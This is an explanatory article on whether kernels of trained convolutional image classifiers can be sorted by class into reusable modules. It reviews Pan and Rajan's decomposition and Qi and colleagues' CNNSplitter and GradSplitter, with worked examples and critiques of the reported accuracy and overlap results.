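# Class-specific convolution kernels in trained image classifiers, and whether the retained subsets work as modules

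## What it means to say that kernels belong to a class

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that can classify images. It takes a picture, scores each class on a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Most of its computation uses convolution kernels, which are small arrays of learned numbers, and even a modest network has several thousand of them. Ordinary training doesn't assign kernels to classes, but several research groups have tried to sort the kernels of trained networks by class, keeping for "cat" only the kernels responsible for cats. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, split image classifiers into one yes-or-no classifier per class. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*,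 did so by deleting whole kernels. Both groups called the results modules, a term from software engineering, and hoped to reuse and replace them the way programmers reuse and replace parts of a program. Whether that is possible depends on what "responsible for cats" means, and people use the phrase in several senses.

### From an image to class scores

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. A kernel in the first layer is typically a 3-by-3 block of weights for each channel, 27 weights in all, plus one extra number, the bias. The network lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and the bias. Then it slides the kernel along and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. The resulting grid is the kernel's feature map, with high values where the patch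 resembles the pattern in the weights. Most networks of this kind then apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For an input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the value at position $(u,v)$ is

$$F(u,v)=\max\Bigl(0,\; b+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{c,i,j}\,x_{c,\,u+i,\,v+j}\Bigr),$$

where $c$ runs over the channels and $i,j$ over the 3-by-3 patch.

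A kernel uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing, so earlier methods for splitting up networks do not carry over to convolutional layers. In a fully connected layer, each output unit has its own weight for every input, so one unit's weights can be deleted without affecting the other units, whereas deleting one weight of a kernel changes its whole feature map. Pan and Rajan avoided this problem by keeping the weights and storing, for each class, a list of output positions to switch off. Their modules therefore have as many weights as the original network, as Qi and colleagues confirmed from the published code. Removing whole kernels instead gives smaller arrays and less computation.

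Each layer's feature maps are stacked to form the input channels of the next layer. Between some layers, pooling shrinks the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small block. At the end, one or more fully connected layers turn the last maps into class scores. Layers near the input tend to learn general features and layers near the output class-specific ones, so if any kernels belong to a single class, they are probably in the later layers.

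### What removing a kernel does

Qi and colleagues work through a case with two layers. The first has three kernels, and each produces a 4-by-4 feature map, so the second layer receives a block of size 3×4×4. The second layer has two kernels of size 3×3×3, with one 3-by-3 slice for each incoming map. Writing $*$ for the sliding sum, the two outputs are

$$G_j=\max\bigl(0,\; b_j+K_{j,0}*F_0+K_{j,1}*F_1+K_{j,2}*F_2\bigr),\qquad j=0,1.$$

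Deleting the first-layer kernel that produces $F_1$ shrinks the second layer's input to 2×4×4. The slices $K_{0,1}$ and $K_{1,1}$ then have nothing to act on, so they must be deleted too, and both second-layer kernels become 2×3×3. If the input image has a single channel, the two layers together drop from 81 weights to 54, not counting biases. While searching for a good subset, the program multiplies $F_1$ by zero instead, which gives the same outputs and is easy to undo. It trims the arrays once it has chosen a subset.

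The bias $b_j$ and the remaining slices stay the same, although they were trained with the middle term present. Without it, some positive sums fall below zero and are set to zero, and others rise. Each later layer then receives altered input, so the effect of a deletion on the final scores is hard to predict from the deleted kernel alone.

Residual connections complicate the selection of kernels for a class. A residual connection carries one layer's output past the next layer or two and adds it, number by number, to a later layer's output, so both outputs must have the same number of channels. If two connected layers have 64 kernels each and the selection for "cat" keeps 20 in one and 31 in the other, their outputs cannot be added. CNNSplitter, the older of the two methods in Qi and colleagues' paper, avoids this by always removing the same number of kernels from both layers, which here could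 mean keeping 11 kernels that the class does not need. MwT, a later method by some of the same researchers, trains the network for separation from the start. It leaves the selections unequal and pads the outputs with channels of zeros, which adds almost no computation (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Modularizing while Training*).

Both papers describe the repair as matching channel counts. But addition also pairs channels by position, so the module can compute what the masked network computed only if the zeros are in the positions of the missing maps. Repairing with extra kernels also affects measurement, because any count of the "cat kernels" will include some that are there only to make the addition possible.

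### The usual networks and pictures

Most of the experiments use two sets of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 604,388 training and 26,032 test photographs of the digits 0 to 9.

Two of the four networks, VGG16 and the similar SimCNN, are plain stacks of 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, each with 4,224 kernels. The last six convolutional layers of VGG16 hold 3,072 of its kernels, so the percentage of kernels kept mostly reflects how many are kept in those layers. The other two, ResNet18 (3,904 kernels) and the smaller-scale ResCNN (12 convolutional layers, 4,288 kernels), have residual connections. With ordinary training, all four reach roughly 90 to 93 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95 to 96 per cent on SVHN. A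 network with 4,224 kernels has $2^{4224}$ possible subsets for each class, so every method needs a shortcut for choosing among them.

These are small problems. In CIFAR-10, "recognising a cat" means telling it from nine other classes in very low-resolution images. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks for class-specific subnetworks, called circuits, in networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

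### Responding, sufficing, being needed

A researcher who says that some kernels belong to the class "cat" may mean only that their feature maps have larger values for cat pictures than for others. Checking this requires no change to the network. A stronger claim is that the kernels are sufficient, so that the network can still recognise cats when all the other kernels are removed. Or the researcher may mean that the kernels are necessary, so that the network fails on cats without them, and specific, so that it still works on the other classes.

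Testing the last two claims requires intervening on the network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) gives simple versions of the tests. The sufficiency test keeps only the class's kernels, masks the rest, and measures accuracy on images of the class. The necessity test masks only the class's kernels and measures accuracy on the same images; low accuracy means the kernels were necessary. Testing specificity also requires measuring the same masked network's accuracy on all the other classes.

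The figures below are invented. They describe five possible kernel subsets for "cat" in a network that, when intact, correctly classifies 90% of the images in every class. All five subsets respond more strongly to cats than to anything else.

| Subset (invented) | Kept alone: cats accepted | Kept alone: other images rejected | Removed: accuracy on cats | Removed: accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
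| A | 99% | 3% | 88% | 90% |
| B | 91% | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| C | 40% | 95% | 9% | 88% |
| D | 92% | 94% | 5% | 14% |
| E | 91% | 93% | 9% | 89% |

Subset A classifies nearly every picture as a cat, so its 99% is not evidence that it can recognise cats. B recognises cats, but removing it barely affects the network because other kernels can do the same work. Removing C ruins accuracy on cats and little else, but C cannot recognise cats alone, perhaps because it relies on general-purpose kernels from early layers that the selection left out. D passes both tests on cats, but it would be a poor candidate for a cat module because removing it also ruins accuracy on every other class. Only E meets all the conditions.

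The whole network would score like D. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of language models, notes that the full model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so the two tests mean little unless the subset is also small.

Subset A has real counterparts. Qi and colleagues warn that if one keeps only the kernels selected for a class and reads off the original output layer, that class can score highest whatever the picture shows. They therefore add a small trained head that gives a yes-or-no answer. The same problem makes a result hard to interpret in the study of FedAvg, a way of training one network on data spread over many machines. The study trained a small CIFAR-10 network across ten machines with very different mixes of classes. The merged network got 0.0% of cats right, but the 41 units selected for cats, kept alone, got 100%. The study concludes, with support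 from other tests, that the network still contains usable structure for cats which its final layer fails to use. That may be so, but the sufficiency score counts only cat pictures, so a subnetwork that called everything a cat would also get 100%. The necessity score for cats, 0.0%, doesn't help because accuracy was already zero before any units were removed. The evidence for birds is better, since accuracy fell from 82.1% to 28.0% when the bird units were removed.

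In practice, too, a kernel's response to a class does not reliably show whether the network needs that kernel. The evidence comes from studies of single units, which in a convolutional layer are single kernels. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) scored each unit by how far its average activation for the class that activated it most exceeded its average for the other classes. The score was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy depended on the unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because removing a unit that responded to beds greatly damaged accuracy on bed-related classes while barely changing the total. Even when accuracy is measured class by class, the link is weak. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, gives a correlation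 of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy loss in any one class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), summarising this work, reports that the class harmed by removing a unit is not always the one the unit responds to.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that one reason for such weak effects is redundancy, since other units can compensate for a missing one. Removing several hundred kernels at once is a harsher test, so the single-unit results do not settle whether a whole class subset is necessary. They do show that we cannot infer that a unit is necessary for a class from its response to that class.

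All of these claims depend on the images used to select the kernels. Anani and colleagues report that swapping a few of these images for equivalent ones can change the selected circuit unpredictably. One circuit for "African crocodile" included a unit for birds, presumably because birds appeared in some of the crocodile photographs.

### Modules in software, and what people want from them

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, described a software module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". He expected three benefits: separate teams could work with little communication, one module could change drastically without changes elsewhere, and a reader could study the system one piece at a time. His example was a small program that builds an index of text lines, divided in two ways. When each processing step was a module, changing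 how the program stored its lines meant changing every module, whereas if one module hid the storage format, only that module had to change. Parnas added that the two versions could be identical as running code, so for him modularity depended on what each programmer had to know and could not be determined from the finished program.

Larry Constantine developed the concepts of coupling and cohesion in the mid-1960s and first published them in 1968, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Larry L. Constantine*. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, define coupling as the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules. Cohesion is how closely the elements inside one module belong together, and it is strongest when they all serve a single function. They also warn against splitting existing programs into modules, because overlapping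 code makes this hard to do without adding complexity, and the resulting modules may contain elements with no meaningful relation to one another, which they call coincidental binding.

Modules cut from a finished network tend to overlap heavily, which is Qi and colleagues' main reason for training with separation in mind. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), they divide the field into post-training and during-training methods. They also change the meaning of the terms they borrow from software engineering. Cohesion becomes the overlap between the kernels used for different images of one class, and coupling the overlap between the kernels of different modules. Both are counts of shared parts, whereas software engineers were concerned with what one module assumes about another. Lee, Seong and colleagues press this objection in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*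 (2026). They argue that software modules have interfaces and contracts about their behaviour, while cuts through networks mostly follow structure, and that it remains unclear whether a channel is a meaningful unit.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Reuse requires only sufficiency. Qi and colleagues want developers to take the best module for each class from several published networks and run them side by side as a new classifier. They also want developers to be able to replace a weak network's score for one class with a module's score. A module that accepts cats and rejects everything else is enough for either use, whether or not its parent network depended on those kernels.

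Repairing a classifier can require kernels that are specific to one class. Pan and Rajan's example is Google Photos, which had tagged a Black woman as a gorilla; Google responded by suppressing the label. They propose replacing the faulty "gorilla" module with one from a sound model, dropping it, or using working modules to check doubtful answers. They concede that dropping the module leaves the original misclassification unsolved. Each of their modules runs as a separate classifier, so removing one leaves the others intact. Cutting the class out of the shared network itself would remove other classes too, unless the kernels were specific to it.

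Interpretation is the most demanding use. Anani and colleagues hope that circuits will help people debug failures, audit networks for bias and edit them selectively. Showing that some subset of kernels could recognise crocodiles is not enough for these purposes, because the full network might recognise them in another way.

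## Kernels selected by what they respond to

The quickest way to look for a class's kernels is to run images of that class through the trained network and record what responds. This requires no retraining, and the records are easy to interpret because a value that ReLU sets to zero passes nothing on to the next layer. Pan and Rajan built two methods on such records, one for fully connected networks and one for convolutional ones. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a retrospective from their laboratory, describes the first result as showing that decomposition is possible at all, but the significance of that result depends on what the modules still contain.

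### The version for fully connected networks

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split up 16 small networks. Each had one to four hidden layers of 49 units and sorted pictures of handwritten digits, letters from A to J, clothes or Japanese characters into ten classes. Making a module takes three steps, shown here for the digit 0.

The program first runs up to 1,000 training pictures of the digit zero through the network and checks each hidden unit's value before ReLU. If the value is zero or less, the program deletes the weights leading into that unit, its bias, and most of the weights leading out. A deleted weight stays deleted, so a unit keeps its connections only if it is active for every picture. This can remove almost all of a network's weights, so the program stops deleting once fewer than 10% of the last layer's weights remain.

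The remaining network labels every picture a zero. Pan and Rajan compare this to deleting a condition and one of its branches from a program, so that the other branch runs on every input. The second step therefore runs pictures of the other digits through the network and restores the original incoming weights of any unit they activate.

Pan and Rajan tried four recipes for this step and scored each by running all ten modules on every test picture. If exactly one module recognized its class, they chose that class. Otherwise, they chose the class of the module with the highest probability. Modules combined this way form a composed model. The best recipe handles the target class first and then restores what the other classes need. In the output layer, it restores weights only for classes to which the network gives a probability above 50%. This recipe lowered accuracy by 0.29 points on average.

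Reversing the order, so that the zeros went last and deleted what the other digits had restored, reduced the composed models' average accuracy to 22.93%, where guessing would get 10%. Two of the 16 networks still reached 84% and 96%, and their modules overlapped about as much as under the other recipes. In the other 14, the modules had almost nothing in common and accuracy averaged 13%, so the recipe that separated the classes best produced nearly useless modules.

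The third step, which Pan and Rajan call channeling, reduces the ten outputs to two, "0" and "not 0". It keeps the weights into the "0" output and averages each hidden unit's weights into the other nine. In a four-class network, for example, a hidden unit with weights of 1.2 to "0" and −0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 to the other three outputs would get a weight of 0.2 to "not 0".

Averaging the weights makes the "not 0" score the average of the other classes' scores, which can be far below the highest of them. Suppose a picture of a 7 scores 8 for "7", 2 for "0" and zero for every other class. The "not 0" score is then 8/9, which is less than 2, so the module for 0 accepts the picture. The composed model still gets the answer right because the module for 7 is more confident. The composed model can therefore be accurate even if its modules often accept the wrong pictures.

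After a further step that merges last-layer units serving only the other classes, the composed models lost 0.01 points on average, and nine of the 16 matched or beat the original network. The average loss was this small because one network, for letters, gained 3.45 points. The other 15 lost about 0.24 points on average. In the nine successful cases, an average of 33.79% of the connections were inactive, so the modules still contained about two thirds of the network.

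### Recording positions instead of deleting weights

This method does not work for convolutional layers because they share weights. On a 32-by-32 image with a padded border, one first-layer kernel computes 1,024 output values, so deleting its weights to switch off one value would also affect the other 1,023. Pan and Rajan's convolutional program therefore keeps the weights and lists the output positions to switch off.

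The program fills the list with every position at or below zero for the first cat picture. Each later cat picture can only take positions off. Suppose a feature map has four positions, and three cat pictures give these invented values before ReLU:

| Cat picture | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Positions on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 1, 3, 4 |
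| Second | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1, 4 |
| Third | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |

Position 1 was the only one that was never positive, so the cat module switches off only that position. The convolutional program keeps a position if at least one picture activated it, whereas the 2020 program would have kept a unit only if every picture did. The more varied a class's pictures are, the fewer positions its module switches off and the more it resembles the whole network.

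If ReLU comes directly after the convolution, switching off these positions does not affect the cat pictures that produced the list, because ReLU would have set the same values to zero. In a residual network, some outputs go through an addition first, where negative values do matter. Switching off the positions mainly affects pictures of other classes, which lose values the network needs to recognise them, so the module accepts everything, as in 2020.

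The remedy is also the same. The program runs as many pictures of other classes as of the target class, and takes any position they activate off the list. With 200 classes and 1,000 target pictures, it runs five pictures from each of the other 199 classes. Channeling then reduces the outputs to two. Finally, the program removes units in the fully connected layers that mainly serve the "other" output, and adds the matching positions in the last convolutional layer to the list.

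Pan and Rajan also tried tracing further back, to the input. This rarely finds much to remove, because a position can be listed for removal only if every output that depends on it is already listed. With 3-by-3 kernels, those outputs usually fill nine positions in every feature map of the next layer. The extra tracing changed the average overlap between the modules and the network by only 0.01, and they dropped it.

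The modules are slow to run because each one keeps all the network's weights. When Qi and colleagues ran the published code on CIFAR-10, the original network classified the test pictures in 2.2 seconds, while the ten modules, run one after another, took 4,542.6 seconds, about 2,065 times as long. Running ten full-size networks accounts for a factor of ten. The rest comes from looking up and zeroing the listed positions, which better code could presumably speed up. Qi and colleagues were proposing a rival method, but the tenfold slowdown follows from the design of the modules.

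### What decomposition costs

Pan and Rajan tested the method on residual networks (ResNets) with 20, 32 and 56 layers. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of pictures in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 100,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the highest-scoring class is right, and top-5 accuracy if the right class is among the five highest. The last column gives the Jaccard index between the modules and the full network. This is the number of parts they share divided by the number in at least one of them, so 1 means they are identical.

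| Data set and network | Trained network, top-1 | Composed modules, top-1 | Points lost | Overlap with full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 44.5% | 41.2% | 3.3 | 0.52 |
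| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 45.7% | 44.9% | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-20 | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-32 | 31.8% | 31.5% | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-56 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 1.1 | 0.71 |

The modules lost an average of 1.77 points of top-1 accuracy and 0.85 points of top-5. Pan and Rajan call this a small loss and the modules "significantly different" from the networks they came from. The table supports both claims, but mostly for different modules, since those that lost little accuracy generally kept most of the original network. In the six cases where the overlap with the original network was above 0.6, the modules lost at most 1.1 points. In the three where it was 0.52 or less, they lost 2.2, 3.3 and 6.7 points.

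Before the program traced back through the fully connected layers, the average loss was 3.46 points and the average overlap was 0.50. On Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-32, tracing back raised accuracy from 21.0% to 31.5% and overlap from 0.33 to 0.72. This is odd for a step meant to remove units. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from making the modules more like the original network.

The networks were also weak, partly because Pan and Rajan left out batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers, to shorten training. A loss of 0.6 points from 33.2% is therefore weak evidence of what a strong classifier would lose. The losses were sometimes much larger in a harder test, which recombined modules from different networks.

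### Ranking kernels by how strongly they respond

Pan and Rajan's record is all or nothing. A position that reached 0.01 for one cat picture counts the same as one that reached 10 for all of them. The graded alternative gives each kernel a score for each class and ranks the kernels by it. Qi and colleagues add up all the values in a kernel's feature map for one picture, then average these sums over the pictures of the class. For kernel $k$ and $m$ pictures of class $n$, the score is

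$$R_n(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{u,v}F_k^{(i)}(u,v),$$

where $F_k^{(i)}(u,v)$ is the value at position $(u,v)$ of the feature map for picture $i$. They reason that weak feature maps contain small values, often zeros, which have little effect on later layers.

Take three kernels with 2-by-2 feature maps and two cat pictures, again with invented numbers:

| Kernel | First cat picture | Second cat picture | Score for cats | Score for trucks |
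|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0+3+1+0 = 4 | 2+2+0+2 = 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 1+0+2+0 = 3 | 0+3+0+0 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0+0+1+0 = 1 | 0+0+0+0 = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Selecting the top two kernels for cats keeps A and B and drops C. Kernel A ranks first, although it responds more strongly to trucks, because the score uses only the target class. Comparing responses across classes would rank B first, but that measures selectivity, which the ablation studies have shown is a poor guide to which kernels the network depends on.

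The score also doesn't account for what the next layer does with the feature map. If the next layer multiplies A's values by weights near 0.1 and B's by weights near 1, B contributes more despite its lower score. We also can't compare scores between layers, because the score sums 1,024 values for a first-layer map of a 32-by-32 picture and may sum only four for a late-layer map. Qi and colleagues avoid that problem by ranking kernels only against others in the same layer. In CNNSplitter, they use the ranking only to sort kernels into groups, then use a search to choose which groups to keep.

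### Most kernels respond to every class

Selecting kernels by response works only if different classes activate different kernels, and in an ordinarily trained network they mostly don't. Qi and colleagues followed a VGG16 network through 200 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, counting a kernel as used for an image if its feature map contained any nonzero value. Throughout training, the network used most of its kernels for each image, and images of different classes shared most of their kernels, as did images of the same class.

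Some overlap is unavoidable when each class uses so much of the network. If cats and trucks each activate 80% of the kernels, at least 60% must respond to both, and the Jaccard index between the two sets is at least 0.6. In the same experiment, a network that Qi and colleagues trained to keep its classes apart used far fewer kernels per picture, so the heavy sharing comes from ordinary training, not from convolution itself.

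Their test for use is lenient, however, because a kernel in an early layer counts as used if just one of its 1,024 values is positive. A stricter threshold would give smaller sets, possibly with less overlap. The experiment does rule out sorting kernels by whether they respond at all, at least in this network. Pan and Rajan record positions, which is more fine-grained because it lets them switch off part of a feature map, but their modules also overlapped heavily with the full network.

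A newer approach uses response strength during training, so it affects how the network develops. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides a layer's units into blocks and activates one block for each input. It chooses the block by activation energy, a measure of how strongly the block responds, without using class labels. This design ensures that the network uses the block that responds, whereas in a network trained the ordinary way, researchers have to establish that link between response and use.

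### From active to responsible

A kernel can respond to cats without helping the network recognise them. Suppose its feature map adds 2 to both the "cat" score and the "dog" score. If a cat picture scores 5 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", removing the kernel leaves 3 and 2, and the network still chooses "cat". Both selection methods above would keep this kernel.

Qi and colleagues found signs that many kernels are dispensable. They removed growing shares of the kernels in one layer at a time, from 10% to 90%, and measured accuracy over all classes after each removal. In some layers, removing 90% of the kernels lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point, while in others, removing particular kernels lowered it sharply. Ordinary networks use most of their kernels for every picture, so many of the dispensable kernels were probably active. However, accuracy over all classes can hide a much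 larger loss in a single class.

The opposite error, leaving out a kernel that matters, is more damaging to a module. Suppose a kernel detects wheels. It does not respond to cats, but for trucks it adds 2 to the "truck" score and subtracts 2 from the "cat" score. A truck picture that scores 4.5 for "truck" and 1 for "cat" would score 2.5 and 3 without the kernel, and the network would label it a cat. Removing the kernel changes no cat picture's score, so records made from cats alone would not show that it matters.

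This is why Pan and Rajan's first step kept producing modules that accept everything. The same problem came up in their group's later work on recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences one element at a time. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) warns that a module built from the units most active for one class may recognise only that class. The paper's method restores any unit that is active for some of the pictures or texts from other classes.

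Restoring units helps a module reject other classes but makes it larger. A cat module needs whatever the network uses to recognize trucks, ships and dogs, and restoring all of that would bring back nearly the whole network. Restoring less keeps the module small, but its ability to reject other classes then depends on a handful of examples. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training pictures per class, so using equal numbers of target and other pictures would leave two or three from each of the other 199 classes. Such a sample could easily contain no pictures of an unusual kind of truck, and so miss a kernel that responds only to those.

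If a unit followed directly by ReLU was never active for any cat picture in the sample, it contributed nothing to the scores of those pictures. But we can't tell from activity records whether the module needs the unit to reject other pictures, or which of the active units it could do without. Qi and colleagues similarly argue that activation is only an indirect measure of a kernel's relevance, and that a more direct way is to remove kernels and see how well the remaining module performs.

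## Kernels selected by searching for a subset that still classifies

A search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible modules. A network with 4,224 kernels has $2^{4224}$ candidate modules for each class, a number with 1,272 digits. *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) puts the total for ten classes at $10\times2^{4224}$. The number of choices is larger than that, because the paper's program, CNNSplitter, scores ten modules together as a composed model, and there are $2^{42240}$ ways to pick one module for each class. CNNSplitter samples these combinations with a genetic algorithm. GradSplitter, which Qi and colleagues added in 2023, uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the networks.

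### CNNSplitter: mixing and altering the best candidates

CNNSplitter reduces the number of choices in its search by keeping or dropping kernels in groups. For each class, it ranks the kernels in a layer by the activation score from the previous section, then cuts the ranking into ten groups if the layer has fewer than 256 kernels and 100 groups otherwise. In VGG16, this replaces 4,224 yes-or-no choices with 940, which still leaves about $10^{283}$ candidates per class. Each group holds between two and 13 kernels of similar rank. The search can drop a top-ranked group and keep a low-ranked one.

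The program chooses its starting modules using the layer-by-layer removal test described earlier. A layer counts as insensitive if removing 90% of its kernels lowers accuracy by no more than about five points. The starting modules drop a random 10% to 50% of the groups in sensitive layers and 50% to 90% in insensitive ones.

CNNSplitter begins with 100 such modules for each class and writes each one as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per group. It scores them and keeps the 50 best as parents. In the crossover step, it takes two parents at random, cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the tails to make new modules. With eight groups, for example, cutting the parents 11010011 and 10110100 after the third digit produces 11010100 and 10110011. In the mutation step, it flips each digit with a probability of 0.1. It then scores the 100 new modules and repeats the cycle for up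 to 200 generations, with a rule for stopping early.

Qi and colleagues describe 0.1 as a typically small mutation rate, but in VGG16 it flips about 94 of the 940 digits in every new module. It also moves modules towards keeping half their groups, so a module that keeps 30% of them will keep about 34% after mutation, and one that keeps 80% will keep about 74%. CNNSplitter's finished modules hold 53% to 62% of the kernels, so their size may partly reflect the mutation rate rather than how many kernels are needed to recognise the class.

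### How CNNSplitter scores a candidate

The score, which Qi and colleagues call fitness, combines two measurements on pictures held back from training:

$$\text{fitness}=0.9\times\text{accuracy}+0.1\times\text{difference}.$$

Accuracy is the share of pictures that the composed model classifies correctly. Each module contributes only its own class's score from the original output layer, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Difference is one minus the Jaccard index, averaged over all pairs of modules, so it rises as the modules share fewer kernels. Without this term, the search could do well by keeping every kernel in every module.

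The final test results for SimCNN on CIFAR-10 show how the two terms trade off. Ten full copies of the network would have an accuracy of 89.77% and a difference of zero, for a fitness of 0.808. CNNSplitter's modules reached 86.07% with a difference of 0.528, for a fitness of 0.827. With that difference, the modules could lose up to 5.9 points of accuracy before their fitness fell below that of the full copies, and they lost 3.70.

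The formula has no term for the number of kernels. Keeping a kernel that a module doesn't need can even raise the score, because a kernel that few other modules have makes the modules more different. At the overlap CNNSplitter reached on this network, adding a kernel raises the difference if at most two of the other nine modules already have it.

With 100 modules for each of ten classes, there are $100^{10}$ possible composed models per generation, too many to score. CNNSplitter therefore builds the ten-class model in stages. It splits the classes into five pairs and tests all $100^2$ combinations within each pair, or 50,000 small models in total. It keeps the best 100 from each pair and joins four of the pairs into two four-class models, testing 20,000 combinations. It then runs 10,000 tests to join these into an eight-class model and another 10,000 to add the remaining pair. Each generation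 requires 90,000 tests and takes 80 to 95 seconds. Each module receives the fitness of the best full model it belongs to.

The shortcut depends on modules that work well in a small group also working well in the full one. This could fail for similar classes. If cats are paired with trucks and dogs with ships, the first stage never tests whether the cat module rejects dogs, and it may discard the modules that best tell cats from dogs before the two classes are in the same group.

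### GradSplitter: training the masks

GradSplitter stores one real number per kernel for every module instead of grouping the kernels. Ten modules of a 4,224-kernel network therefore need 42,240 numbers. If the number is above zero, the module keeps the kernel. Otherwise the program multiplies the kernel's feature map by zero. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Gradient descent adjusts a number according to how much the error would change if the number moved slightly. This doesn't work directly for an on-off switch, because moving a mask number from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the kernel on and the error unchanged. Qi and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. If $x$ is the stored number, $x_b$ is the resulting 1 or 0, and $L$ is the quantity to minimise, the program uses

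$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\approx\max\Bigl(-1,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b}\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

The program estimates how $L$ would change if the switch could move smoothly, limits the result to between −1 and 1, and uses it as the gradient for the number behind the switch. Suppose a kernel's number is 0.0020 and the estimated gradient is 0.8 at each step. With a step size of 0.001, the number falls to 0.0012, then to 0.0004, then to −0.0004, and the kernel switches off. It can switch back on because the program still computes the kernel's feature map before multiplying it by zero, and can therefore estimate the effect of switching the kernel on.

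All the numbers start out positive, so every module begins as the full network. Qi and colleagues also tried starting with random positive and negative numbers, which could remove useful kernels at the start and slowed the search. When all the numbers started out negative, every feature map was zero and training made little progress.

Each module also gets its own yes-or-no head, which takes the masked network's ten class scores and passes them through a layer of ten units and then a single unit, whose output is a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 means that the picture belongs to the target class. The heads and the masks train together to minimise

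$$L=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i+0.1\,r,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the composed model gives to the correct class of picture $i$, $m$ is the number of pictures, and $r$ is the share of kernels the modules keep. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the model is confidently right. Suppose it is 0.30 with all the kernels and 0.32 with 40% of them. The total is then 0.40 for the full modules and 0.36 for the smaller ones, so the smaller ones are better. The cross-entropy measures the ten modules' joint answer, and no term grades each module's yes or no separately.

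The heads start with random weights, so the error is at first a poor guide to which kernels matter. GradSplitter therefore trains only the heads for the first five passes through the data. It then repeats a seven-pass cycle, training masks and heads together for five passes and the heads alone for two, so that accuracy can recover from the latest removals. The full run takes 145 passes. In the example Qi and colleagues plot, the share of kernels kept fell quickly over the first 40 passes and then levelled off, while accuracy stayed close to the original network's.

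The two programs therefore optimise different things. CNNSplitter penalises overlap between modules and ignores their size, while GradSplitter penalises size and ignores overlap.

### What each search kept and what it cost

Qi and colleagues ran both programs on the same four networks. The accuracies below are for composed models on test pictures, and the kernel figures are averages over the modules.

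| Network and data | Original accuracy | CNNSplitter accuracy | CNNSplitter kernels kept | GradSplitter accuracy | GradSplitter kernels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 86.07% | 61.96% | 88.90% | 41.22% |
| SimCNN, SVHN | 95.41% | 93.85% | 52.79% | 95.67% | 35.18% |
| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.41% | 85.64% | 58.26% | 89.08% | 40.63% |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 95.06% | 93.52% | 54.03% | 94.70% | 30.48% |
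| Average | 92.66% | 89.77% | 56.76% | 92.09% | 36.88% |

CNNSplitter lost an average of 2.89 points of accuracy and GradSplitter lost 0.58. CNNSplitter lost about 1.5 points on SVHN but 3.70 and 4.77 on CIFAR-10. On ResCNN with CIFAR-10, CNNSplitter's composed model made about 50% more errors than the original network.

The SVHN rows may report results on an easier problem than they seem to. In 2022, Qi and colleagues wrote that they had trained the SVHN networks only on the digits 0 to 4. The 2023 paper reports the same accuracies but presents SVHN as a ten-digit dataset and doesn't mention the restriction. If the earlier description is right, these networks have five modules each, and random guessing would be about 20% accurate.

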